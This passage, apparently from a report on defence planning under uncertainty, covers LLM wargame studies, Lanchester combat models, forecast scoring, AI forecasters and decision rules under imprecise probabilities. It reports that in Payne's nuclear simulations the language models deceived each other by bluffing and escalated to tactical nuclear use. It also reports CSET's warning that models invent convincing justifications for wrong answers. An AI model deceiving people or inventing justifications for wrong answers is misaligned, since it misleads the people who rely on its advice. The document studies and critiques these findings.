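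A high chance of victory and strong domestic support also made the model's answers to the same prompt vary more, in every scenario except the one about defending a partner. The model was therefore least consistent when its answers most favored fighting. The scale may explain part of this, because scores near the bottom have little room to vary.

A bigger problem is that every scenario ended with the question of whether the model would order an invasion of Country B, even where that wording didn't fit. In the partner scenario, Country B is the ally asking for protection, and in the humanitarian scenario, the plan involves no ground troops. The partner scenario received the highest average score, 43, presumably because the model interpreted "invasion" as "intervention", but it may not have interpreted the question the same way every time.

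Chupilkin then gave one scenario to four more models and called the results "remarkably consistent". Some effects did have the same direction in all five models, such as domestic support, which raised the score in each. But the average score was 2 for GPT-4o and 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, and a high chance of victory made Sonnet less willing to invade. If a ministry had used one of these models to play its enemy, the enemy's aggression would have depended heavily on which company's model it chose.

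Training data may explain some of the answers. The scenarios closely resemble Iraq in 2003, Ukraine in 2022 and a possible war over Taiwan, and models were trained on a great deal of commentary about all three. A model that answers against invading may be repeating the verdict of that commentary, which a leader at the time would not have had. The large sample does not solve this problem. Of the experiment's 64,000 answers, 21 per cent scored above 50, but this figure measures how one program responds to one set of prompts, not the chance that a leader in such a crisis would go to war.

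Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a longer game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, so it could bluff. The models deceived each other and reasoned at length about what the opponent believed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever gave in.

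Payne's results also depend heavily on the set-up. In games with no fixed end, GPT-5.2 was restrained and won none. When told of a deadline, it escalated sharply and won three-quarters of its games. The models also faced no real consequences for using nuclear weapons, and had been trained on the classic books on nuclear strategy that Payne used to interpret their behaviour. No human teams played the same game, so the 95 per cent figure could reflect the models, the rules or both.

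For a defence ministry, language models are probably most useful as an easy way to find moves that its officers had not considered. Staff can check whether a suggested attack is feasible without assuming that the model behaves like the enemy. The studies are more directly relevant if either side intends to use such a model to advise its commanders, because the model's tendencies would then affect the real crisis. The ministry should then test the exact version and instructions that the commanders will use.

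### Mapping where the result flips

A simple simulation can try every combination of a few inputs, which a few dozen wargames cannot. Analysts who explore a model this way run it across the whole plausible range of values, rather than starting with the most likely ones, and look for the boundary at which the winner changes.

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised a suitable model during the First World War, and Cancian and colleagues note that American models of whole Cold War campaigns used his laws to calculate losses. Suppose Blue has *B* drones and Red has *R*, and each fleet hunts the other. If every drone can attack any enemy drone, each side's losses per minute depend on how many enemies are attacking and how effective each one is:

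Blue's losses per minute = *r* × *R*

Red's losses per minute = *b* × *B*

Here *b* is the number of Red drones that one Blue drone destroys per minute, and *r* is the number of Blue drones that one Red drone destroys per minute. The quantity *b*B² − *r*R² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, Red runs out of drones first and Blue wins. Fleet size is squared in this *square law* because a larger fleet both does more damage and spreads the enemy's attacks over more targets.

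Let Blue have 100 drones and Red 150, equally effective to begin with. AI then multiplies Blue's effectiveness by *m*, which might be anything from 1 to 3. Blue wins if

*m* × 100² > 150²

so the result flips at *m* = 2.25.

| AI multiplier | Winner | Winner's surviving drones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 112 |
| 1.5 | Red | 87 |
| 2 | Red | 50 |
| 2.25 | Neither | 0 |
| 2.5 | Blue | 32 |
| 3 | Blue | 50 |

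Blue still loses this battle if its AI system doubles the effectiveness of every drone. It could instead win by buying more drones. With a multiplier of 1.5, Blue needs 123 drones, so adding 23 would have the same effect as raising the multiplier to 2.25. A ministry could compare the prices of the two options.

The size of Red's fleet is uncertain too. If Red has 120 drones, Blue needs a multiplier above 1.44 to win, and if Red has more than 173, even a multiplier of 3 is not enough. Running the model over every multiplier from 1 to 3 and every Red fleet from 100 to 200 gives a map on which a curved boundary separates Blue's wins from its losses. Blue wins on 40 per cent of this map, but if the analysts had considered only Red fleets of 100 to 150, Blue would win on 71 per cent, even though the boundary would be in the same place. Because the percentage depends on the ranges the analysts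 chose, it can't be treated as a probability, just as the share of wargames won can't. Planners who choose options by testing them against many simulated futures need the boundary itself.

Red can move the boundary by using AI of its own. If that AI makes Red's drones one and a half times as effective, Blue needs a multiplier of about 3.4 to beat 150 of them, which is outside the range.

The boundary also depends on which model of combat applies. The square law assumes that every drone can find a target and that no attacks are wasted on drones already destroyed. If the drones instead meet one at a time, as they might among hills or buildings, a fleet's strength is proportional to its size rather than to the square of its size. Under this *linear law*, Blue wins if *m* × 100 > 150, so the boundary falls to 1.5. For any multiplier between 1.5 and 2.25, Blue wins under the linear law and loses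 under the square law, so a ministry that measured its own drones perfectly would still need to know how the two fleets would meet.

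## Evidence from expert judgement and forecasts

The CSIS wargames could show what happens if American forces use bases in Japan, but not how likely Japan is to allow it. Planners who want an estimate of that likelihood have to ask people or, now, AI systems. In both cases, the best guide to how much to trust the answer is the forecaster's record on questions whose outcomes are now known.

### Asking for a probability and scoring it

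"Will massed drones threaten our airfields?" is a poor question because almost any event could count as a yes. The ministry could instead ask whether, before the end of next year, an attack by at least 200 drones in one night will stop flights at a military airfield for 24 hours or more. Advisers who disagree about drones could still agree afterwards on whether that happened.

Some advisers resist putting a percentage on the chance of an attack. An interviewer can then offer a choice between two bets with the same prize. One pays out if the attack happens, and the other if a ball drawn blind from a bag of 100 is red. Suppose the adviser prefers the bet on the bag when it holds 40 red balls, and the bet on the attack when the bag holds 20. The interviewer tries numbers in between until the adviser has no preference. If that happens at 30 red balls, the adviser's probability of an attack is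 30 per cent.

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. It counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores zero. Suppose two advisers forecast the same two events, and only the first happens. The bold adviser gives each event a 90 per cent chance, and the cautious one gives each 60 per cent.

| Adviser | First event (happened) | Second event (did not) | Brier score |
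|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Cautious | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | 0.26 |

Someone who had said 50 per cent both times would have scored 0.25 and beaten them both.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters get the best expected score by saying what they believe. An adviser who thinks an event 70 per cent likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Claiming 90 per cent to sound decisive would raise the expected score to 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50 per cent.

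### How sure national security officials are

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, all attending advanced military courses. Each judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

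| What officials said | How often the statement was true |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 32% |
| 90 per cent | 57% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |

When officials answered 0 or 100 per cent, claiming complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of officials did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50 per cent throughout. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they had some relevant knowledge, but overconfidence worsened their scores by more than this knowledge improved them.

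The officials also tended to overestimate the probability of whatever statement they were given. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely the reverse was. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions tested this way, they added up to 110 per cent. An officer asked only whether a drone attack will succeed will therefore probably give too high a figure. The ministry would do better to have the officer divide 100 per cent between "most drones get through", "some do" and "almost none do".

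Brief training improved officials' scores. A randomly chosen group first spent an average of two minutes reading a short explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), almost entirely because they claimed less certainty. The trained group still did worse than someone answering 50 per cent every time. Each official took only one survey, so the study did not measure how long the effect lasts.

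These were quick answers to a survey, and intelligence agencies take more care over their forecasts. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident, and another of American intelligence estimates on nuclear proliferation, which were overconfident at first but improved. His advice to give a likely outcome a probability closer to 60 per cent than 90 is sensible for an adviser with no forecasting record, but it would have made the Canadian analysts' good forecasts worse.

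So the ministry needs to keep records of its own advisers' forecasts. About 20 forecasts made with 90 per cent confidence would be enough to identify an adviser as overconfident as Friedman's officials, who would be right about 11 times instead of 18. The ministry would need closer to a hundred such forecasts to distinguish an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time from one who is right 80 per cent of the time.

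### Distant and unfamiliar questions

The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, identified a small group of unusually accurate "superforecasters". According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish what would happen from what would not as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Even superforecasters therefore become less accurate the further ahead they forecast, though their accuracy declines more slowly. A 300-day horizon is less than a tenth of the ministry's ten-year programme.

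There is little evidence on the accuracy of longer-range forecasts because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term dangers, including AI and nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. A ministry therefore has no strong reason to prefer a drone specialist to a good generalist for a three-year forecast, though it would still want the specialist to explain how the drones work.

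Unfamiliar questions are also hard to forecast. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it for the details of the case. The less a question resembles past ones, the less evidence they have for a base rate, and the method can then fail badly, as it has in forecasts of AI progress.

### Experts on the speed of AI

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well the best AI system would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress.

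The case is less dramatic than a four-year error suggests. A reader pointed out below the article that the score meant 5 problems solved out of 15. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a score of 5 out of 15 is 12 to 62 per cent. But the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests.

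In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts were somewhat closer. Todd says he underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months took six to 18. But company heads have products to sell, and almost any optimist would have looked accurate over a period of fast progress.

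Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, offers two explanations for why experts' forecasts of AI progress have been too slow. One is that AI abilities rise together, so many missed forecasts may amount to a single piece of bad luck. The other is that in AI, starting from base rates works worse than extending a trend, such as the one linking computing power to performance. The experts' next forecasts may be fine if the first explanation is right, but will be too slow again if the second is.

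Even without settling this, the ministry can see that its advisers' median date for self-targeting drones could well be too late, though it is harder to say by how much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The nine years between the earliest and latest of these dates are nearly as long as the whole air-defence programme.

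### AI systems as forecasters

Testing an AI forecaster on past events is difficult because its training data may include the outcomes, and instructing it to ignore them does not work reliably. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) instead tested five language models on the conflict between Iran, Israel and the United States, which began after the models' training had ended. They picked 11 moments from 27 February to 6 March 2026 and gave the models news published before each one. The models assigned probabilities to 42 questions, such as whether Gulf states would become targets, and the researchers compared these with what had happened by the time they wrote the paper, later in March.

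Their score is 1 minus the average gap between the probability and the outcome, so a model that always answered 50 per cent would get 0.5.

| Subject | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
| Escalation and spread to new countries | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |

The models did best on the consequences of Qatar halting its gas production. They did worst, averaging 0.55, on questions asked after nine countries had become involved, including whether more would join and whether several would send ground troops. Opposition politicians' support for joining the attack swayed Gemini 3.1 Flash's answer on Britain's role, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more weight to the absence of British warships from the Gulf.

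The gap between economic and political questions is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only nine questions were economic, and some were easy, such as whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile. Unlike the Brier score, the score used here also favours overconfident answers. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a model's expected score is 0.58 for answering 70 per cent and 0.70 for answering 100 per cent. Li and colleagues warn that assertive answers can inflate the results, and they treat the numbers as secondary to the models' reasoning. No human forecasters answered the same questions.

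Some answers may also reflect later news. One answer quoted for 28 February discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March. News sites often update articles without changing the original publication time, which could explain the discrepancy.

Forecasting competitions allow a comparison between AIs and people. In September 2026, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants on a forecasting website. Other AIs came second and fifth. The winning AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. But Hindustan Times notes that the cup covers only four months and does not necessarily attract the world's best forecasters.

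Other comparisons suggest that AI systems and human forecasters perform about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several systems statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own test, although the superforecasters had last supplied predictions in 2024. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions settled so far are mostly short-range. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is fair.

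*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in a contest over the summer of 2026, a difference well within the range of chance. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so a ministry that averages many people's forecasts should first drop forecasters with poor records.

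On short-term questions about public events, a good AI forecaster is now about as accurate as a professional and far cheaper. One company charges a few dollars for a forecast that takes ten minutes, while a panel of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. The ministry's staff could ask the same question every morning and see when the forecast changes. Forecasts about secret weapons will probably be less accurate, because the news contains little about them.

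### Chances of success on a commander's screen

Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, has reviewed decision-support systems of the kind that might show a commander a "73 per cent chance of success" beside each plan. It distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as software's calculation of where a missile will land, from predictions about people. Nobody has an accurate model of how an enemy commander will respond to the missile, and CSET regards part of that uncertainty as irreducible. Data from real combat are scarce, and deception and sensor placement distort the data that exist. CSET thinks traditional intelligence work can be more valuable for predicting what people will do.

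The figure of 73 per cent is also more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. Analysts would need about 840 comparable operations to measure a success rate near that level to within three percentage points. They could instead simulate 10,000 battles and get 73.2 per cent with a sampling error of less than one point. But as with wargames, more runs would not correct a wrong assumption, such as one about how heavy jamming will be.

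A language model can also invent a convincing justification for a wrong answer. CSET warns that this can make people more willing to accept bad recommendations, and that the habit of trusting a machine over one's own judgement may matter most under stress. It recommends that commanders set out when and where the software may be used, that operators qualify on it and that units record its errors. These records would let the ministry score frequent predictions, such as when the next raid will arrive, but records for whole campaigns would take far too long to accumulate.

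Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, has a more basic objection to using AI to judge whether a war can be won, which is that success means different things in different wars. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. Renic adds that will, luck and morale are hard to measure, so a system trained on measurable factors will neglect them.

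Planners can partly solve the problem of definition by asking for a separate probability for each outcome. Human forecasters can't measure morale either, but they can allow for it by being less certain. Renic is more persuasive about what a probability leaves out. In Libya in 2011, software would surely have forecast a quick NATO victory correctly, but that forecast would not have prompted anyone to ask what would happen to the country afterwards.

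### Questions experts can usefully answer

Planners need forecasts conditional on their own choices, and these are easy to misread. Suppose alarming and calm years are equally common, and buying interceptors cuts the chance of an attack by a third in both.

| Year | Chance of attack if the ministry buys | Chance of attack if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 20% | 30% |
| Calm | 4% | 6% |

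The ministry buys in nine out of ten alarming years but only one out of ten calm ones. Attacks then follow 18.4 per cent of the years with a purchase and 8.4 per cent of those without. An adviser asked "If we buy, how likely is an attack?" could truthfully answer 18.4 per cent, which makes the purchase look dangerous because the ministry buys mostly in alarming years. The ministry should compare buying with not buying under the same warning by asking, "Given what we know today, how likely is an attack within a year if we sign this contract, and how likely if we don't?"

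When a planner asks for a forecast of what would happen under each option, only the forecast for the option chosen can ever be scored. AI systems may also be weaker at these conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

The ministry can often replace a question that nobody can answer well with one that is near, checkable and tied to a decision.

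| What the ministry wants to know | What it can usefully ask |
|---|---|
| Will our air defences work in ten years? | If we fire 100 of these interceptors at fast drones next spring, how many will hit? |
| How quickly will the enemy's software improve? | By the end of next year, will most drones recovered at the front be able to steer themselves when jammed? |
| Could we keep up in a long war? | If we order 2,000 interceptors now, how many will arrive within 18 months? |

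None of these answers gives the chance of winning the war. If the minister asks for that anyway, the adviser should give a wide range, explain why it is wide, and attach his own scores on questions like those in the right-hand column.

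## Planning with probabilities

The ministry has to place an order even though its tests, wargames and forecasts produce estimates of uneven quality. With probabilistic planning, it can choose among the options by weighting each one's possible losses by their probabilities. After ranking the options, planners change the inputs to see whether the ranking changes.

### Three options and three states

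The ministry can afford only one of three programmes. Option A is a small number of advanced interceptors, built to stop aircraft and long-range missiles. Option B is a large number of cheap counter-drone systems, such as guns, jammers and small interceptors. Option C spreads aircraft and supplies over many sites and trains crews to keep working by hand when their computers fail.

The planners settle on three states. In S1, AI changes little. In S2, AI makes massed drone attacks effective. In S3, the drones are just as effective, and AI-aided attacks also disable the defenders' networks. The losses below are invented and are given in points on one scale, which combines the price of the programme with the damage the country would suffer in the war.

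| Option | S1: AI changes little | S2: drones effective | S3: drones and network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, few advanced interceptors | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| B, many cheap counter-drone systems | 25 | 20 | 90 |
| C, dispersal and manual fallbacks | 45 | 50 | 70 |

An option's *expected loss* is the sum of its losses, each multiplied by the probability of its state. If the planners put S1 at 70 per cent, S2 at 20 and S3 at 10, the expected loss of A is

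0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 29

| Probabilities of S1, S2 and S3 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 29 | 30.5 | 48.5 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 43 | 36.5 | 51.5 |

A is the better choice under the first set of probabilities and B under the second, although S1 is the most likely state in both. The choice also depends on the losses: under the first set, B would be better if a cheaper contract cut its loss in S1 from 25 to 22.

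### Which side of the threshold

The ministry can avoid much of the argument about probabilities by working out where the ranking flips. Compared with A, B loses 15 points more in S1, 40 fewer in S2 and 10 fewer in S3. B is therefore the better buy if

40 × P(S2) + 10 × P(S3) > 15 × P(S1)

With the probability of S3 held at 10 per cent, B is better than A once the probability of S2 passes about 23 per cent. Three advisers who put S2 at 30, 40 and 60 per cent don't need to resolve their disagreement, because B is better on all three estimates. An adviser who can't choose between 35 and 45 per cent may still be sure that the figure is above 23. The interviewer who uses a bag of 100 balls needs to ask only whether the adviser would rather bet on S2 or on drawing a red ball when 23 of the balls are red.

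Option C scores 20 points higher than B in S3, but 20 lower in S1 and 30 lower in S2. C can have a higher expected score than B only if S3 is more likely than S1 and S2 combined, so anyone who thinks S3 is less likely than not can drop C.

A threshold applies only while the planners hold the other inputs fixed. The 23 per cent threshold holds only if any increase in S2 comes out of S1. If the planners instead fix S1 at 70 per cent and divide the remaining 30 per cent between S2 and S3, B is better only while S3 stays below 5 per cent. In that case, a greater danger of network attacks favours A, because such attacks add 70 points to B's loss and only 40 to A's.

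In the 2000s, Congress considered a similar purchase, jammers to protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles. *Should We Protect Commercial Airplanes Against Surface-to-Air Missile Attacks by Terrorists?* (von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan, 2006) assumed a 50 per cent chance that terrorists would attempt an attack within ten years. It also assumed that a missile would hit 80 per cent of the time, that one hit in four would cause a crash, and that a crash would cost the economy $100 billion. Jammers were assumed to deter half the attempts and deflect 80 per cent of the missiles. The expected cost was about $19 billion without jammers and $15 billion with them, including $10 billion for the equipment.

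Von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan found that the jammers were worth buying if the chance of an attempt was above 37 per cent, which they rounded to 40 when they briefed officials. Only three of their 17 inputs mattered much: the chance of an attempt, the economic loss and the price of the equipment. How often a damaged plane could land safely hardly affected the result, though people had argued fiercely about it.

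Both supporters and opponents of the jammers criticized any single result that went against them. Von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan eventually stopped presenting a single result and let officials change the inputs on a screen, starting from two opposing sets of assumptions. This was sensible, because their starting price was low. At the RAND estimate they cite, $35 billion over ten years, and with the other inputs unchanged, the jammers would not have paid for themselves even if an attack had been certain.

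They also considered it most important to study how terrorists would respond, perhaps by switching to weapons that the jammers could not stop. The ministry's table has the same weakness, because it uses the same probabilities for both options. With S1 at 60 per cent, S2 at 30 and S3 at 10, the expected loss is 34 for A and 30 for B. But if buying B led the enemy to work harder on network attacks, and so moved six percentage points from S2 to S3, B's expected loss would rise to 34.2, slightly above A's. Planners should therefore estimate the probabilities separately for each option.

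### The case for stating a probability

If a minister accepts the loss table, puts S3 at 10 per cent and buys A to keep the expected loss low, he is acting as though the probability of S2 were below 23 per cent, even if he refuses to put a number on it. In the Bayesian view, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, he would do better to say so and let others challenge the figure.

In *War and Chance*, Jeffrey Friedman (2019) argues that nobody can logically support a foreign policy decision without believing that its chances of success are high enough to make it worthwhile. One chapter, *Subjective Probability and International Politics*, adds that analysts can always clearly express any insight their judgements contain, including as a percentage.

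In 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff said in a report to President Kennedy that the plan for the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who wrote the report later said that the chiefs had meant odds of about three in ten. The head of the Marine Corps took the report to mean that the plan should work, and Kennedy came to believe the chiefs had endorsed it. Stating the odds as a number would have prevented that misunderstanding.

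In 2011, President Obama asked his advisers whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Their estimates of the probability ranged from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent, and he complained that they had given him "not more certainty but more confusion". It might have helped to set a threshold for acting. If a raid had been worth its risks at any probability above 25 per cent, for example, the advisers would not have needed to agree on a number, because all their estimates were higher.

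Friedman also separates probability from confidence, meaning how sound a basis the analyst has for the estimate. An analyst can put the chance of heads on a coin toss at 50 per cent with high confidence. He might also give a candidate a 50 per cent chance of winning an election he has not followed, but he would have hardly any confidence in that estimate.

Some officers and scholars think such estimates are too unreliable to use. Friedman quotes James Mattis, a former US defence secretary, who wrote that nobody can scientifically predict the outcome of a military action. Friedman answers that if that were true, nobody could say one plan had a better chance than another, and debating plans would be pointless. His argument rebuts the extreme position but not the milder one that only rough judgements are possible. He answers the milder view with an analysis of nearly a million geopolitical forecasts,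 in which analysts could reliably estimate probabilities with numerical precision. But that analysis, like other forecasting records, can't show that anyone could be as precise about a war ten years away.

### Ellsberg's bets

The Bayesian argument also assumes that people's choices reveal probabilities. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage had shown that if a person's bets obey certain rules of consistency, an observer can infer the person's probabilities from the bets. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), written at RAND, describes bets for which many reasonable people break these rules and do not wish to obey them.

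An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Offered $100 for guessing the colour of the next ball, many people would rather bet on red than on black. Offered the same prize for a wider bet, many of them prefer "black or yellow", which covers exactly 60 balls, to "red or yellow", which might cover anything from 30 to 90. If these choices revealed probabilities, the first would mean

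P(red) > P(black)

and the second would mean

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

P(yellow) appears on both sides of the second line, so that line reduces to P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first. No set of probabilities fits both choices. People seem to avoid bets whose odds they do not know.

Ellsberg collected these answers informally and gave no counts, though he reported that Savage himself broke the rules and stood by his choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), many experiments have since found the same pattern, but some of them suggest it is rarer than most people think.

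The pattern could also mislead the interviewer with the bag of balls. An adviser who dislikes unknown odds might prefer the bag with 23 red balls even if he believes S2 is more than 23% likely. The interviewer can check for this by also offering a choice between a bet that S2 will not happen and a bag with 77 red balls. An adviser who prefers the bag both times has shown that he dislikes unknown odds, and the interviewer cannot tell from his answers which side of the threshold he would put S2 on.

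Ellsberg expected this behaviour where information is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. His examples included the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, both of which the ministry is dealing with. A Bayesian would object that the best estimate already includes the bad possibilities, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. Ellsberg's imaginary planner replies that he would rely on his best guess "if we were betting with pennies", but when the stakes are high he wants to know how much he might reasonably expect to lose. This reply explains the planner's caution but does not show that caution leads to better results, and Ellsberg did not claim that it does.

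Another explanation, which the encyclopedia attributes to the economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein, is that people suspect whoever offers a bet of having an advantage over them. A defence ministry has good reason for that suspicion, since an enemy chooses its attack after studying the defences. But planners can include the enemy's choice in the calculation, as with the shift from S2 to S3, and keep using ordinary probabilities.

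A stated probability can also be arbitrary. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once put a 90 per cent chance on human-level AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018. He later dismissed this as gibberish and asked, "Where did I even get those numbers in the first place?" If the ministry put such a number into its table, it could still calculate an expected loss to one decimal place, so a precise result doesn't show that the probability behind it was well founded.

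Friedman is right that an order for interceptors commits the ministry to a view, but that view need not be a single number.

### Working with a range

An *imprecise probability* is a range or set of probabilities that planners use when they can't defend a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. The ministry's advisers could be such a committee. They all give S3 10 per cent, but their estimates for S2 range from 10 to 50 per cent, which leaves 40 to 80 per cent for S1.

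| Option | Expected loss if S2 is 10% | Expected loss if S2 is 50% | Worst in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 44 | 44 |
| B | 31 | 29 | 31 |
| C | 48 | 50 | 50 |

C is worse than both A and B throughout the range, so the committee can reject it unanimously. Whether A or B is better depends on which adviser is right. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* defines *maximality* as the rule of preferring one option to another only if the first does better under every probability in the set. Under this rule, the ministry may buy either A or B.

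A stricter rule is to choose the option whose worst expected result is best, which here is B, at 31. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares this rule with others. The rule still uses probabilities, unlike the worst-case rule, which compares only the largest loss in each row of the original table.

Ellsberg proposed a compromise between the best guess and the worst reasonable expectation. Let *c* be the planners' confidence in their best guess, from 0 to 1. Each option's score, where lower is better, is then

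*c* × best-guess expected loss + (1 − *c*) × worst expected loss

If the best guess for S2 is 20 per cent, A's two figures are 29 and 44, and B's are 30.5 and 31. Planners with a confidence of 0.75 would score A at about 33 and B at about 31, so they would buy B, even though A has the lower expected loss on their best guess. They would buy A only with a confidence above about 0.9. Ellsberg noted that his rule tends to favour familiar options, because people usually know less about how a new one will perform. The ministry could apply that warning to B, because B's loss of 20 in S2 depends on cheap interceptors that the ministry has barely tested.

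Having several rules is also a weakness, since planners with the same range can reach different answers. The philosopher Adam Elga has argued that no plausible decision rule fits sets of probabilities, a challenge that *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* tries to answer. The ends of the range can also be as arbitrary as a single number. If the committee had stopped at 20 per cent for S2, A's worst expected loss would have been 29, and A would have been the best choice under every rule described here.

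Averaging the advisers' estimates would avoid the need for a range, but it can produce a view that none of them holds. In a case adapted from the encyclopedia, one adviser gives effective drones and effective network attacks a one-in-three chance each, while another gives each a two-in-three chance. Both think the two developments are independent. Their average is 50 per cent for each development and about 28 per cent for both together. If the developments were independent, the chance of both would be 25 per cent, so the average implies a link that neither adviser believes in.

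### Small chances, first guesses and missing outcomes

Montgomery and Nelson describe several ways in which people misuse probabilities, including rounding small chances down to zero. They report that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they considered such a plot highly unlikely. In the ministry's case, A leads B by only 1.5 points at probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. If losing the war counted as 1,000 points, a 0.2 per cent chance of a defeat that B would have prevented would add about 2 points to A's expected loss and put B ahead. Planners should therefore multiply a small chance by the size of the loss before deciding to ignore it.

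Another failing is *anchoring*, in which the first estimate someone hears influences every later one. Montgomery and Nelson think anchoring is more likely when planners start from a single scenario. Suppose the first briefing puts S2 at 10 per cent, and later evidence justifies 30. If the planners raise their estimate only halfway, to 20, it stays below the threshold and they buy A. The first figure may itself have been too low. If the adviser behind it was as overconfident as the NATO officials in Friedman's survey, correcting the error would raise S2 above the threshold. The ministry can limit anchoring by having advisers write down their estimates separately before anyone speaks.

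Planners also tend to consider only outcomes they already know about. The ministry's list, for example, has no state in which network attacks succeed but drone attacks fail. Omitting a state gives it a probability of zero, even though no one has decided that it is impossible.

The ministry could reserve 5 per cent for "something else" and scale the other probabilities down. It can't estimate the loss in an undescribed state, but it can calculate how large the loss would have to be to change the choice. A's lead of 1.5 points would disappear if A's loss in that state were about 29 points greater than B's. The planners can then look for an attack that would do that much more damage to a few expensive interceptors than to many cheap ones, such as a strike on the only depot that can repair the expensive ones.

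## Planning with possibilities

The ministry's staff cannot tell what to prepare for from the 5 per cent it reserved for "something else". In possibilistic planning, they would start by describing possible attacks.

The sociologist Lee Clarke made the general case for thinking in possibilities from his work on disasters. In *Worst Cases* (2005), he complains that people equate thinking in probabilities with reason, so they think it irrational to worry about an unlikely catastrophe such as a nuclear meltdown. He would put consequences first. His 2008 article *Possibilistic thinking* adds the statistical argument that large disasters do not form a meaningful distribution resembling a normal curve. But he presents the approach as a complement to probability and says it should not ignore likelihood.

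A ministry planning with possibilities would generate scenarios, discard the impossible ones, rank the rest by the harm they would do, and prepare for those at the top. Its staff might list three scenarios: drones destroy every coastal radar in one night, an attacker feeds false tracks into the air-defence network, and a swarm of small quadcopters crosses an ocean on one battery charge. They could discard the third, because no battery a small quadcopter can carry holds enough energy. If they judged the loss of the radars to be the worse of the other two, they might buy spare radars and store them inland.

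### What counts as possible

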